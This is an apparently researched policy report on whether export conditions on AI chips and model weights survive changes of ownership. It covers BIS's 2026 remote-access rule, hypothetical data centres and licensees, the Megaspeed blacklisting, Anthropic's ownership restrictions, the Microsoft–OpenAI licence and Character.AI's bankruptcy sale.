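The study would also have to be large. Suppose 5 percent of recipients break a condition within a few years if their owner stays the same, and 10 percent do if their owner changes. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 430 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. By 2022, the State Department had made only about 50 Blue Lantern checks on acquired companies.

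## What happens to conditions on exported AI chips when ownership changes?

Since November 19, 2026, a data centre in Norway may need an American licence because a company in Shanghai has bought one of its customers, even if no chip has moved. Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations applies this requirement to whoever holds the chips, including holders who never signed anything. Unlike Cedar's promise about its cameras, the condition cannot lapse when someone else gets hold of the equipment. It can still go unchecked if the data centre doesn't find out that its customer has been sold.

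### Who can change hands around one cluster

Suppose a company called Fir runs a data centre near Oslo with 2,000 Nvidia H100s, chips widely used to train AI models. Fir may own neither the building nor the chips. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, BIS acknowledged in a 2025 rule that different companies may own the data centre, own the chips, secure them and use the computing power. Someone else may have lent the money for the chips.

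| Party | What it controls | What may change if somebody buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Title to the chips, and who may lease them | It may end Fir's lease or sell the chips |
| Operator (Fir) | Daily access and the choice of customers | New managers may accept different customers |
| Landlord | The building, its power supply and its doors | People working for a new owner may be able to reach the machines |
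| Lender | Usually little until the borrower defaults, then the chips or the shares of the company that owns them | The buyer gets the same rights |
| Cloud customer | The work it runs on the chips it rents | The same account may start serving a new parent |

Each of these companies may also have an ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership. Selling that parent can put new people in charge of Fir or its customer without changing any contract between the two companies.

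Lenders matter because AI chips are valuable enough to borrow against. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023 and arranged another $7.5 billion in 2024. Borrowers often put the chips in a separate company set up for the loan, so after a default the lender can take either the chips or that company's shares. If it takes the shares, the chips still have the same legal owner.

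Export rules limit whom the lender can sell to. If it seized Fir's chips, it would need a licence to sell them to the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese group. A lender has good reason to read the export conditions before making the loan, because they affect the chips' resale price. After a default, it has less reason to uphold those conditions, since it wants a quick sale at a high price.

### What section 744.24 covers

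Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain chips like the H100. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since November 17, 2023, this has also applied to their subsidiaries in any country. But BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how the new rule narrows that position. Until November, a Chinese group's Norwegian subsidiary needed a licence to buy Fir's chips but could rent all 2,000 without one.

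BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or transfer them within a country, if the sender knows that the data centre receiving them will provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 contains China and more than 20 other countries under American arms embargoes. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS considers applications case by case, and exempts commercial recommender systems such as those that online shops use.

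A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of *total processing performance*, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, take the number of operations it can perform per second at its peak, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the chip can use several lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

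1,979 × 8 = 15,832

It takes about 758 Nvidia H100s, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, to reach the threshold of 12 million. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 are enough. For comparison, xAI's Colossus data centre had 100,000 H100s in 2024.

Splitting a customer's work between data centres does not necessarily avoid the limit. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

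Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out, so Fir cannot protect itself by not asking who owns its customers. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries. These checks go further than the licence requirement. A 20 percent Chinese stake in a customer would not normally make the Chinese shareholder its ultimate parent, but Fir should still find out about it.

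The condition also applies after delivery. If Fir starts supplying a significant volume to a Chinese-owned customer years later, whoever makes the transfer, whether the chips' owner, the data centre's operator or someone else, needs a licence from BIS. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the person holding the chips took no part in the original sale. The requirement also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

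### A Chinese company buys a customer

Hazel, a Finnish AI company with Finnish owners, rents 1,000 of Fir's H100s, or about 15.8 million TPP. Fir has no Chinese-owned customers and needs no licence for this service. In March 2027 a company in Shanghai buys all of Hazel's shares. Hazel keeps its name, staff and contract, and the chips stay in their racks near Oslo.

Hazel's ultimate parent is now in China, and Hazel's share of the cluster is above the threshold. On the most natural reading, Fir needs a licence to keep serving it. Data centres that were serving Chinese-owned customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. This grace period would not help Fir, because Hazel became Chinese-owned after the rule appeared. While it waited for BIS to decide, Fir could cut Hazel to 757 H100s, just under the threshold, or stop serving it.

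Fir's lawyers might argue that it has not transferred anything, because BIS's explanation describes a data centre that "starts providing" computing power to companies with a Chinese parent, and Fir is providing the same service to the same company as before. But BIS treats a change of use within one country as a transfer, and under this rule the use depends partly on who owns the customer. Counting the change of ownership as a transfer would also fit the rule's purpose better, since a Chinese group could otherwise avoid the rule by buying companies that already rented chips.

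Fir must also learn of the sale, which is more likely if its contracts oblige customers to report changes of ownership.

The rules are less clear if Hazel owns its chips and runs them in its own data centre. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on the older requirement for chips going to Chinese-owned companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The November rule may change that for Hazel, because its data centre would be supplying computing power to Hazel itself, which has a Chinese parent.

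### An American operator is sold after delivery

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Chips for a company are exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In return, companies must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

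Hickory, a Texas company, uses this exclusion to bring 5,000 chips to its data centre in Malaysia. A year later the British group Elm wants to buy the business. The result depends on how it does so:

- Elm buys Hickory's shares and leaves its headquarters in Texas. The exclusion covers companies with headquarters in the United States *or* an ultimate parent there, so on that wording Hickory still qualifies. It could receive more chips without a licence, although a British company now directs it.
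- Elm buys the shares and moves Hickory's headquarters to London. The next shipment needs a licence. The 5,000 chips already in Malaysia probably do not, unless BIS treats the sale or the move as a transfer.
- Elm's Malaysian subsidiary buys only the data centre and its chips. The chips have a new user within Malaysia, so this sale needs a licence beforehand.

A Chinese buyer would face more obstacles. New chips for Hickory would need a licence under the older rule on Chinese-owned companies, wherever Hickory was headquartered. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, would also have a chance to block the purchase of an American company.

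Whoever exports or transfers the chips has the duty to report. If Elm buys Hickory after Hickory's suppliers have finished their deliveries, Elm may not appear in any of the suppliers' reports.

### What remains unclear

The rule makes a customer's ownership part of the condition on a chip and binds later holders without their agreement. This settles the two questions that Cedar's case depended on, but leaves several others open.

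BIS's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese-owned customers rent 400 H100s each, this wording leaves unclear whether Fir must count their chips together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping customers from the restricted countries separate from other customers, which suggests the firm takes the stricter reading seriously.

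The threshold also applies to computing speed rather than the total amount of computing. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year can do about 36 times as much work as one who rents 1,000 for a week, but only the second exceeds 12 million TPP. An operator can therefore stay under the threshold by offering fewer chips for longer.

The ultimate-parent test works well for a simple chain of subsidiaries. It is harder to apply to a joint venture with two equal owners, or to an investment fund whose managers and investors are in different countries. A group could also move outside the test by relocating its headquarters, even if the same people remained in charge. Shein, the online clothing company, and Manus, an AI company, both began in China and moved their headquarters to Singapore.

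BIS can fine Fir or put it on the Entity List, but it can't switch off the chips in Oslo. Software that checked a chip's location would not help in Hazel's case, because the chips would still be in the right place. BIS's strongest hold over Fir is probably that Fir will soon need permission to buy more chips, since AI chips go out of date within a few years. It has less hold over an owner who plans to run the old chips until they fail.

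### Chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, where the exclusion for American companies does not apply. The conditions on these licences are mostly secret, because the law generally keeps licences from the US Bureau of Industry and Security confidential.

The best-known assurances come from a contract between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The companies signed a security agreement, which they had negotiated in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The *New York Times* reported that G42 would remove Chinese equipment from its operations. In May, Smith told Reuters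 that Microsoft could seek damages from G42 through arbitration in London.

The agreement would still bind G42 after a share sale, but a new company that took over its data centres would have to sign too, unless the agreement already covers successors. Outsiders can't check whether it does. Enforcement also depends on Microsoft, which is G42's shareholder, supplier and business partner and so, like Arm in China, could lose income by enforcing its rights. If Microsoft sold its stake, it would probably lose its board seat, which gives it a good way to learn about other changes of ownership.

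Microsoft also runs its own chips in the UAE. It announced in November 2025 that American licences had allowed it to bring in computing power equivalent to 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and that new licences covered another 60,400. A sale of G42 would not change who owns these chips, but it could change who owns the buildings that house them, because G42's subsidiary Khazna is one of the country's main data-centre companies. The Emirati fund MGX and the American investment firm Silver Lake became shareholders in Khazna in early 2025. That sale is not known to have affected any chip licence.

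In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to G42 itself and to Humain, a Saudi AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A Chinese-owned customer would need less than 1 percent of either company's allowance to reach the new threshold. The department announced that both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not say what would happen if either changed owners.

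A month earlier, the Saudi fund had agreed in outline to sell a significant minority stake in Humain to the state oil company, Aramco. The sale would leave Humain's ultimate parent in Saudi Arabia, so it would not trigger the November rule. If Humain still had chips on order, BIS's general advice to seek a new licence after a change in ownership might apply.

State control makes a hostile takeover of either company unlikely, but a government can give the work to another company, as the UAE did when it moved its hacking contracts from CyberPoint to DarkMatter. The November rule would still cover whoever ended up with the chips, but private assurances to Microsoft might not.

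### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, belonged to the Chinese games company 7Road until it split off in 2023, according to the *New York Times*. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the US Entity List gives "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed.

The split may have removed the need for a licence to supply Megaspeed with advanced chips. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but not to an independent Singapore company. Exporters and officials therefore had to establish who really owned Megaspeed. No public evidence shows that anyone arranged the split to avoid the licence requirement.

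Nvidia told the *New York Times* in 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) names Alice Huang, its former chief executive, as the controlling shareholder. Megaspeed has said that she left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). She could have kept her shares, so her departure may not have changed who controlled the company. The case also shows a limit of the ultimate-parent test, which depends on where a parent company has its headquarters. If the controlling shareholder is a person, there may be no parent company.

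In October 2025, the *New York Times* put Megaspeed's purchases at $2 billion. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. The figures may cover different periods, or include orders as well as deliveries.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Huang, then still chief executive. These details come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on November 17, 2026, which *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) summarises. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in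 Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

On November 23 BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their involvement in diverting advanced chips, but did not find that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of the others, Apex, is a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which also denies diverting chips and plans to contest the listing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. Investigations in the United States and Singapore were continuing when Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reported on the listing.

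Megaspeed would have needed a licence to send the chips to China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports a suspicion that the company sold Chinese firms remote access. BIS's earlier opinions had generally allowed such sales. If Megaspeed did only that, its past business may have been lawful, but it would now need a licence to do this on a large scale.

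### Industry's objections

Some of the objections concern data centres that relied on BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 to build businesses around foreign customers, including Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of those earlier arrangements. Operators who don't obtain a licence by February also "face future export restrictions", in BIS's words, for continuing a service they had reason to think was legal. This complaint has some merit, though a government can change its rules for the future, and the operators got 90 days.

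The way BIS introduced the rule has also drawn criticism. The rule took effect on publication, before companies could comment, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027. BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan's article quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. If companies had seen a draft, they might have found unclear points earlier, such as how to add up customers.

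Lost business is another concern. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of figures from a chip research firm, reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business had been delayed or cancelled since the rule, though some of that may only be waiting for licences. In the same summary, the firm estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, which supports tighter controls. Nvidia and other suppliers have long argued that strict controls send foreign customers to Chinese competitors, including in January 2025 against the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, along with its control on exporting model weights.

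Operators can also object that they see a customer's payments but not its shareholders, though the threshold limits how many customers they need to investigate closely. At $2 an hour for each chip, renting 760 H100s costs about $13 million a year, and a data centre can reasonably find out who owns a customer of that size. Ownership is harder to trace when the data centre sells to a reseller, which may divide the same chips among dozens of customers and refuse to name them. Fir would still be responsible for indirect access that it knew about or had deliberately ignored, so it would have to trust the reseller's checks or give up the sale.

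## Can conditions on AI model weights survive a change of ownership?

The November 2026 rule that attached a condition to exported AI chips also removed the only US export control written specifically for model weights. What a new owner may do with a model now depends mostly on the supplier's contract and on whether the supplier ever handed over a copy of the weights.

### Three ways to supply a model

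Suppose Laurel, an American AI developer, has a closed model, one whose weights it has not published. Maple, a Spanish company, wants to use the model in software for hospitals. Two years later Oak, a Swiss group, buys all of Maple's shares.

Laurel could offer *hosted access*, where the weights stay on Laurel's servers and Maple's software sends questions to them over the internet. When Oak buys Maple, Oak gets Maple's account, its contract with Laurel and its saved answers, but no weights, and Laurel can close the account the same day.

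Laurel can't take back the answers, though, and Maple may have used them to train a model of its own. In this process, called distillation, a developer puts a great many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the replies. The new model usually reproduces only part of what the original can do, but it runs without Laurel's help, and Oak gets it along with everything else Maple owns.

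Some customers want the model hosted closer to them because they need fast replies or because the law requires patient records to stay in the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Laurel could put encrypted weights on servers in Maple's data centre and keep the keys. After the sale, Oak's staff could physically access those servers, but Laurel could refuse to supply a key the next time the servers restarted, or delete the weights remotely if it still had a connection.

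This protection is good but incomplete, because a server normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. Some chips keep data encrypted outside the processor even while a program runs, but researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated such defences. Still, Oak would have to break in to get a copy, which is harder to excuse than misusing a file it already had.

Finally, Laurel could hand the weights over. Oak then acquires a working model that it can run, alter and copy without asking anyone. Laurel can withhold updates, technical help and newer models, and sue Maple for breaking the contract. It can also demand that Maple delete the file, but no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone.

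| | What Oak acquires | What Laurel can withdraw | What Laurel can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Maple's account and saved answers | All further use of the model | The answers, and any model trained on them |
| Weights in Maple's data centre, with Laurel holding the keys | The account, the answers and physical access to the servers | All further use, unless Oak defeats the protections | The answers, models trained on them, and any copy Oak extracts |
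| Weights handed over | A working copy | Updates, support and newer models | The copy, and anything made from it |

If Oak bought only the servers holding the file, and not Maple, Laurel might have no contract to rely on and would have to try trade-secret or copyright law. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights.

### The control that nobody enforced

In January 2025 BIS added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to its control list. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, including any later fine-tuning. The 100,000 H100 chips in xAI's Colossus would need about a month to perform that many operations if they ran at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. BIS used the amount of training computation as a stand-in for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

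Anyone sending such weights to another country, or to another holder within a country, needed a licence, and for most destinations the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would apply a presumption of denial. BIS reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights might have the model's abilities permanently, and that after even one diversion it would be hard to stop further copying. The control also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on chips under American jurisdiction, but it placed no new limits on hosted access.

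An exception covered companies in the United States and 18 allied places that took certain security measures, unless their ultimate parent had its headquarters anywhere else. Spain was on the list and Switzerland was not. Laurel could therefore have sent its model to Maple without a licence while Maple had Spanish owners, but would have needed one to send the next version after Oak's takeover gave Maple a Swiss parent.

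The exception's test of the parent company applied when someone exported, re-exported or transferred the weights. A sale of Maple's shares is not clearly any of these, so it may not trigger the test for the version already in Madrid. The same doubt applies to Hazel's rented chips.

The rule also tried to cover models that had not yet left the United States. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a warning about cloud companies that helped train a model above the threshold for a customer whose ultimate parent was outside the listed places. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the finished weights.

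On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the whole AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the text stayed in the regulations, so companies had to decide how much risk to take, as Pillsbury describes. That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the announcement itself counted as a rule.

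The uncertainty lasted 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. BIS said the rule had "never been enforced", and Morrison Foerster confirms that the rescission also removed ECCN 4E091. The condition ended without any recipient of weights having to change owners. The Biden administration had issued the rule a week before leaving office, and the next administration did not want it.

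### What the law still covers

Laurel's closed weights remain subject to the general export rules. Laurel still needs a licence to send them to an embargoed country, to a company on the Entity List, or for a prohibited use such as making chemical weapons. Published weights are mostly outside these rules.

Ownership matters less now than it did under ECCN 4E091, the export control classification for AI model weights. While the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps its 50 percent rule suspended, a company on the Entity List could buy Maple, and the list alone would not stop Laurel from sending Maple its next model unless Maple was acting as a front. Section 744.24 does consider the ultimate parent, but it controls chips rather than model weights.

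With an unlisted buyer such as Oak, nearly everything depends on the contract, including what Maple may use the model for, where it keeps the weights, who may see them, whether it may train other models on the model's answers, and whether it must tell Laurel about a sale.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written an ownership test into its terms. It already refused customers in countries it does not support, including China, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from those countries had continued to use its services through subsidiaries elsewhere. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported country, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by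 companies headquartered in those countries.

The suspended BIS rule covers only the affiliates of listed firms, while Anthropic's rule covers every company from the countries concerned. Anthropic's rule also treats majority ownership as only one example of control, so a 40 percent shareholder who chose the managers might count as controlling a company. This addresses the main objection to a fixed percentage but leaves some customers unsure whether the rule covers them.

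If a company in Shanghai bought a customer like Maple, the customer would become ineligible for Anthropic's services even though its staff and software had not changed. Anthropic could close the account without going to court or waiting for a government to act, but it would first have to learn of the sale. That may be harder when a customer buys access through another company's cloud. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that the ownership rule applies to those customers too.

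A private rule lasts only as long as the supplier wants it, and a supplier that needed money or had new owners could quietly drop it. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive discussed the effect of blocking these sales on revenue with the *Financial Times*. Closing an account also comes too late if the customer has already distilled the model, and Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons for blocking the sales.

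### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has long held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Both companies are American, so this is not an export case, but it shows what happened to a licence for leading models when the supplier changed its ownership structure. Some of the licence's terms depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

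In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of it. Microsoft (2025) announced new licence terms at the same time:

- If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails".
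- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Model weights did not count as research, so Microsoft kept its rights to them.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, limits on computing power would apply to the resulting models.

Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the AGI clause through successive documents, quotes a February 2026 joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft still has a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they no longer depend on AGI. The summary both companies published does not mention the panel, the guardrails or the computing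 limits, and it is unclear whether any of them survive.

The licence survived the restructuring well. Microsoft was a major shareholder and OpenAI's main cloud supplier, and it announced its support for the restructuring together with the new terms. A small foreign partner could not expect such attention. The companies revised the payment term that had depended on somebody declaring AGI, then replaced it with a fixed date six months later. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but a promise with an end date can expire too early, as may have happened at Magnequench.

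The published terms don't cover a takeover of either company. The April amendment also lets OpenAI serve its products through any cloud provider, so more companies may come to house its models, and any of those companies can be sold.

### Character.AI: what a bankruptcy court can add

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. A judge must approve a bankruptcy sale, which gives outsiders a chance to ask for conditions, whereas the buyer and seller in an ordinary share sale can settle the terms in private.

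Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on how a buyer of Character.AI would treat its users' data. The standard contract for bidders, filed on November 5, included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the judge's order approving the sale. The states and a Justice Department official also wanted a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data, and the judge encouraged appointing an ombudsman but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

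Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder for the platform. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the buyer will get the app, the AI models and the users' information, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. State attorneys general say minors hold 2.1 million of the app's more than 21 million American accounts. Disney would separately pay $20 million for certain assets, including a perpetual, non-exclusive licence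 to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The judge was due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8, so neither was final in early December.

The exclusion of minors' accounts is the most reliable of these terms, because the seller can carry it out by withholding those accounts. The announcement also describes the buyer as committed to high safety and privacy standards, but someone would have to monitor that commitment for years. Buyers do sometimes accept limits on later use. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, the winning bidders for its DNA data agreed to new limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025).

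Excluding accounts from a sale is less effective when the sale includes a model. If Character.AI trained its models on teenagers' conversations, the weights will still give the buyer whatever the models learned from those conversations.

If a partner holding Laurel's weights went bankrupt in the United States, Laurel would probably hear about the sale beforehand and could object in court. It would have to act quickly, since Character.AI's auction took place 26 days after the company filed the standard contract. If the partner were Maple, a Spanish court would apply its own rules.

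### Weights need chips, but not many

Model weights have no parts to wear out, so a supplier can't disable them by withholding spares, as the United States did with some of Iran's F-14s. They are more like Iran's G3 rifle factory, which kept making rifles after the 1979 revolution.

A model does need chips to run on. Laurel doesn't make them, so it can't withhold them, and a government that can may find that a copied model needs very few. Suppose Laurel's model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file then takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the number of chips needed to hold the model is

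1,000 / 80 = 12.5

or 13 in practice. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would hold it and leave some memory for the work itself. Together those 16 chips have a total processing performance of about 253,000, which is roughly 2 percent of the 12 million at which section 744.24 requires a licence. A Chinese owner of Maple could rent them in Norway without coming near the threshold.

Sixteen chips would serve only a limited number of users. An owner would need far more to offer the model to millions of people or train a successor, and export controls could make those chips hard to obtain. The controls limit how widely a new owner can use a copied model, but they do not prevent use on a small scale.

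### Does ageing make lasting conditions unnecessary?

A radar may be useful for thirty years, but better models soon surpass a leading AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accounted for this in ECCN 4E091, its export control entry for model weights, by excluding any closed model less capable than the best model whose weights anyone could download. It reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert the weaker model. When BIS set chip allowances for approved foreign companies, it aimed to keep their computing clusters about 12 months behind the leaders, which it counted as one generation.

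Changes of ownership are a much smaller problem if a condition has to last only a couple of years. At the rate of 0.066 ownership events a year estimated earlier for listed companies, a recipient has about a 12 percent chance of at least one event in two years and an 86 percent chance in thirty. AI start-ups may well change hands more often than listed companies, but the chance would still be much lower over two years than over thirty. Short-lived conditions also spare both sides the cost of terms as long as Westinghouse's.

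But a model can fall in the rankings without becoming any less dangerous. If Laurel's model can help an amateur make a biological weapon today, a copy will be able to do the same in ten years. Supporters of short conditions can reply that a free model will have the same ability by then, so the copy adds no risk. That may be true, but BIS's planned comparison would not have established it. BIS meant to use a combination of widely used benchmarks, and a closed model could score below a free one overall while being much better at one dangerous task. This could happen if the publisher had removed hazardous material from the free model's training data.

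Private information in a model's weights stays sensitive for longer than the model's general ability stays useful. If Maple had trained its version of the model on hospital records, some of those records might be recoverable from the weights, and the patients would want them protected for the rest of their lives. A new owner can also use a copy of the model, while it is still good, to train a successor that retains part of its value.

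Ageing is therefore a good reason to let conditions on a general-purpose model end once an equally capable model is free to download, provided that somebody has checked the dangerous abilities separately. The argument is weak for models that contain private data or have unusual hazardous skills. Ageing also doesn't help during the first year or two, when a copy is worth the most and a buyer has the strongest reason to want the company that holds it.

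## Which licence terms would hold through a change of ownership?

A duty to get consent before control changes, combined with an approval that expires within a year or so, would probably give the best protection. An honest seller would have to inform the supplying government in advance, and the expiry date would limit how long a hidden sale could go unnoticed. Both terms work only while the recipient still wants something from the supplier. Limits built into the chips could affect an owner who wants nothing more, but they are mostly proposals.

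| Term | Problem it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to a change of control | Nobody reviews the new owner | Common in loans; part of American security agreements |
| Approval that expires | Nobody looks again after delivery | In use for Korean-owned chip plants in China |
| Buyer signs the original undertaking | The new holder promised nothing | In use for some American arms approvals |
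| Partner government's guarantee | The supplier can't reach the new owner | In use for arms; available for data centres |
| Right to suspend service or buy back | A violation has no consequences | Suspension is common; no public buy-back term for AI chips is known |
| Location checks | Chips move without permission | Prototypes; Congress may require some form of check |
| Renewable chip licence | The owner ignores every other term | Published designs only |

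### Consent before control changes

A change-of-control clause gives one party to a contract certain rights if control of the other party changes hands. Lenders have long used these clauses. Many company bonds, for example, let investors sell them back at 101 percent of face value after a takeover. In *Meso Scale v. Roche*, a ban on assignment did not cover a takeover, and the judge remarked that the parties could have negotiated a change-of-control clause.

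A licence could require Cedar to get consent from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before Dogwood bought it. The requirement should cover every company up to the ultimate parent, because somebody could buy the owner of Cedar's owner without buying any of Cedar's shares. The licence should also define control by more than the percentage owned, so that it covers cases like Arm China and Alpi, though a wide definition leaves more companies unsure whether they need consent.

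Special security agreements are the best evidence that a prior-consent term would hold, because a defence contractor that hid a sale could lose its classified work. A legal duty to report a sale is weaker on its own, as the late discovery of Alpi's sale showed.

Getting consent for a sale takes time, and a buyer may offer less for a company it might not be allowed to buy. If the supplier makes the decision, it can also charge for its consent, much as Westinghouse did for its help with KHNP's filings. That risk would be lower if a government decided, by a deadline, and could refuse only on security grounds.

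### Approvals that expire

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created *validated end-user* status in 2007. A foreign plant with this status can receive certain American goods without its suppliers applying for a licence each time. Only end users that BIS lists by name qualify.

An open-ended approval can stay with a company after a sale, as it did with Intel's memory-chip plant in Dalian, China. The Korean company SK Hynix agreed to buy the plant for $9 billion in 2020 and took control shortly before the United States sharply restricted chipmaking equipment for China, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Washington at first exempted foreign-owned plants. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), which withdrew the plant's validated end-user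 status, still listed it as "Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) Ltd". The old name does not prove that officials had overlooked the new owner, because the last stage of the sale had closed only in March 2025.

The plant probably lost its status because American policy had changed, rather than because of the sale. Samsung had built its own plant in China and lost the same status on the same day, December 31, 2025. BIS called the arrangement a "loophole" because it let foreign companies send equipment to China without specific licences, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities* (2025).

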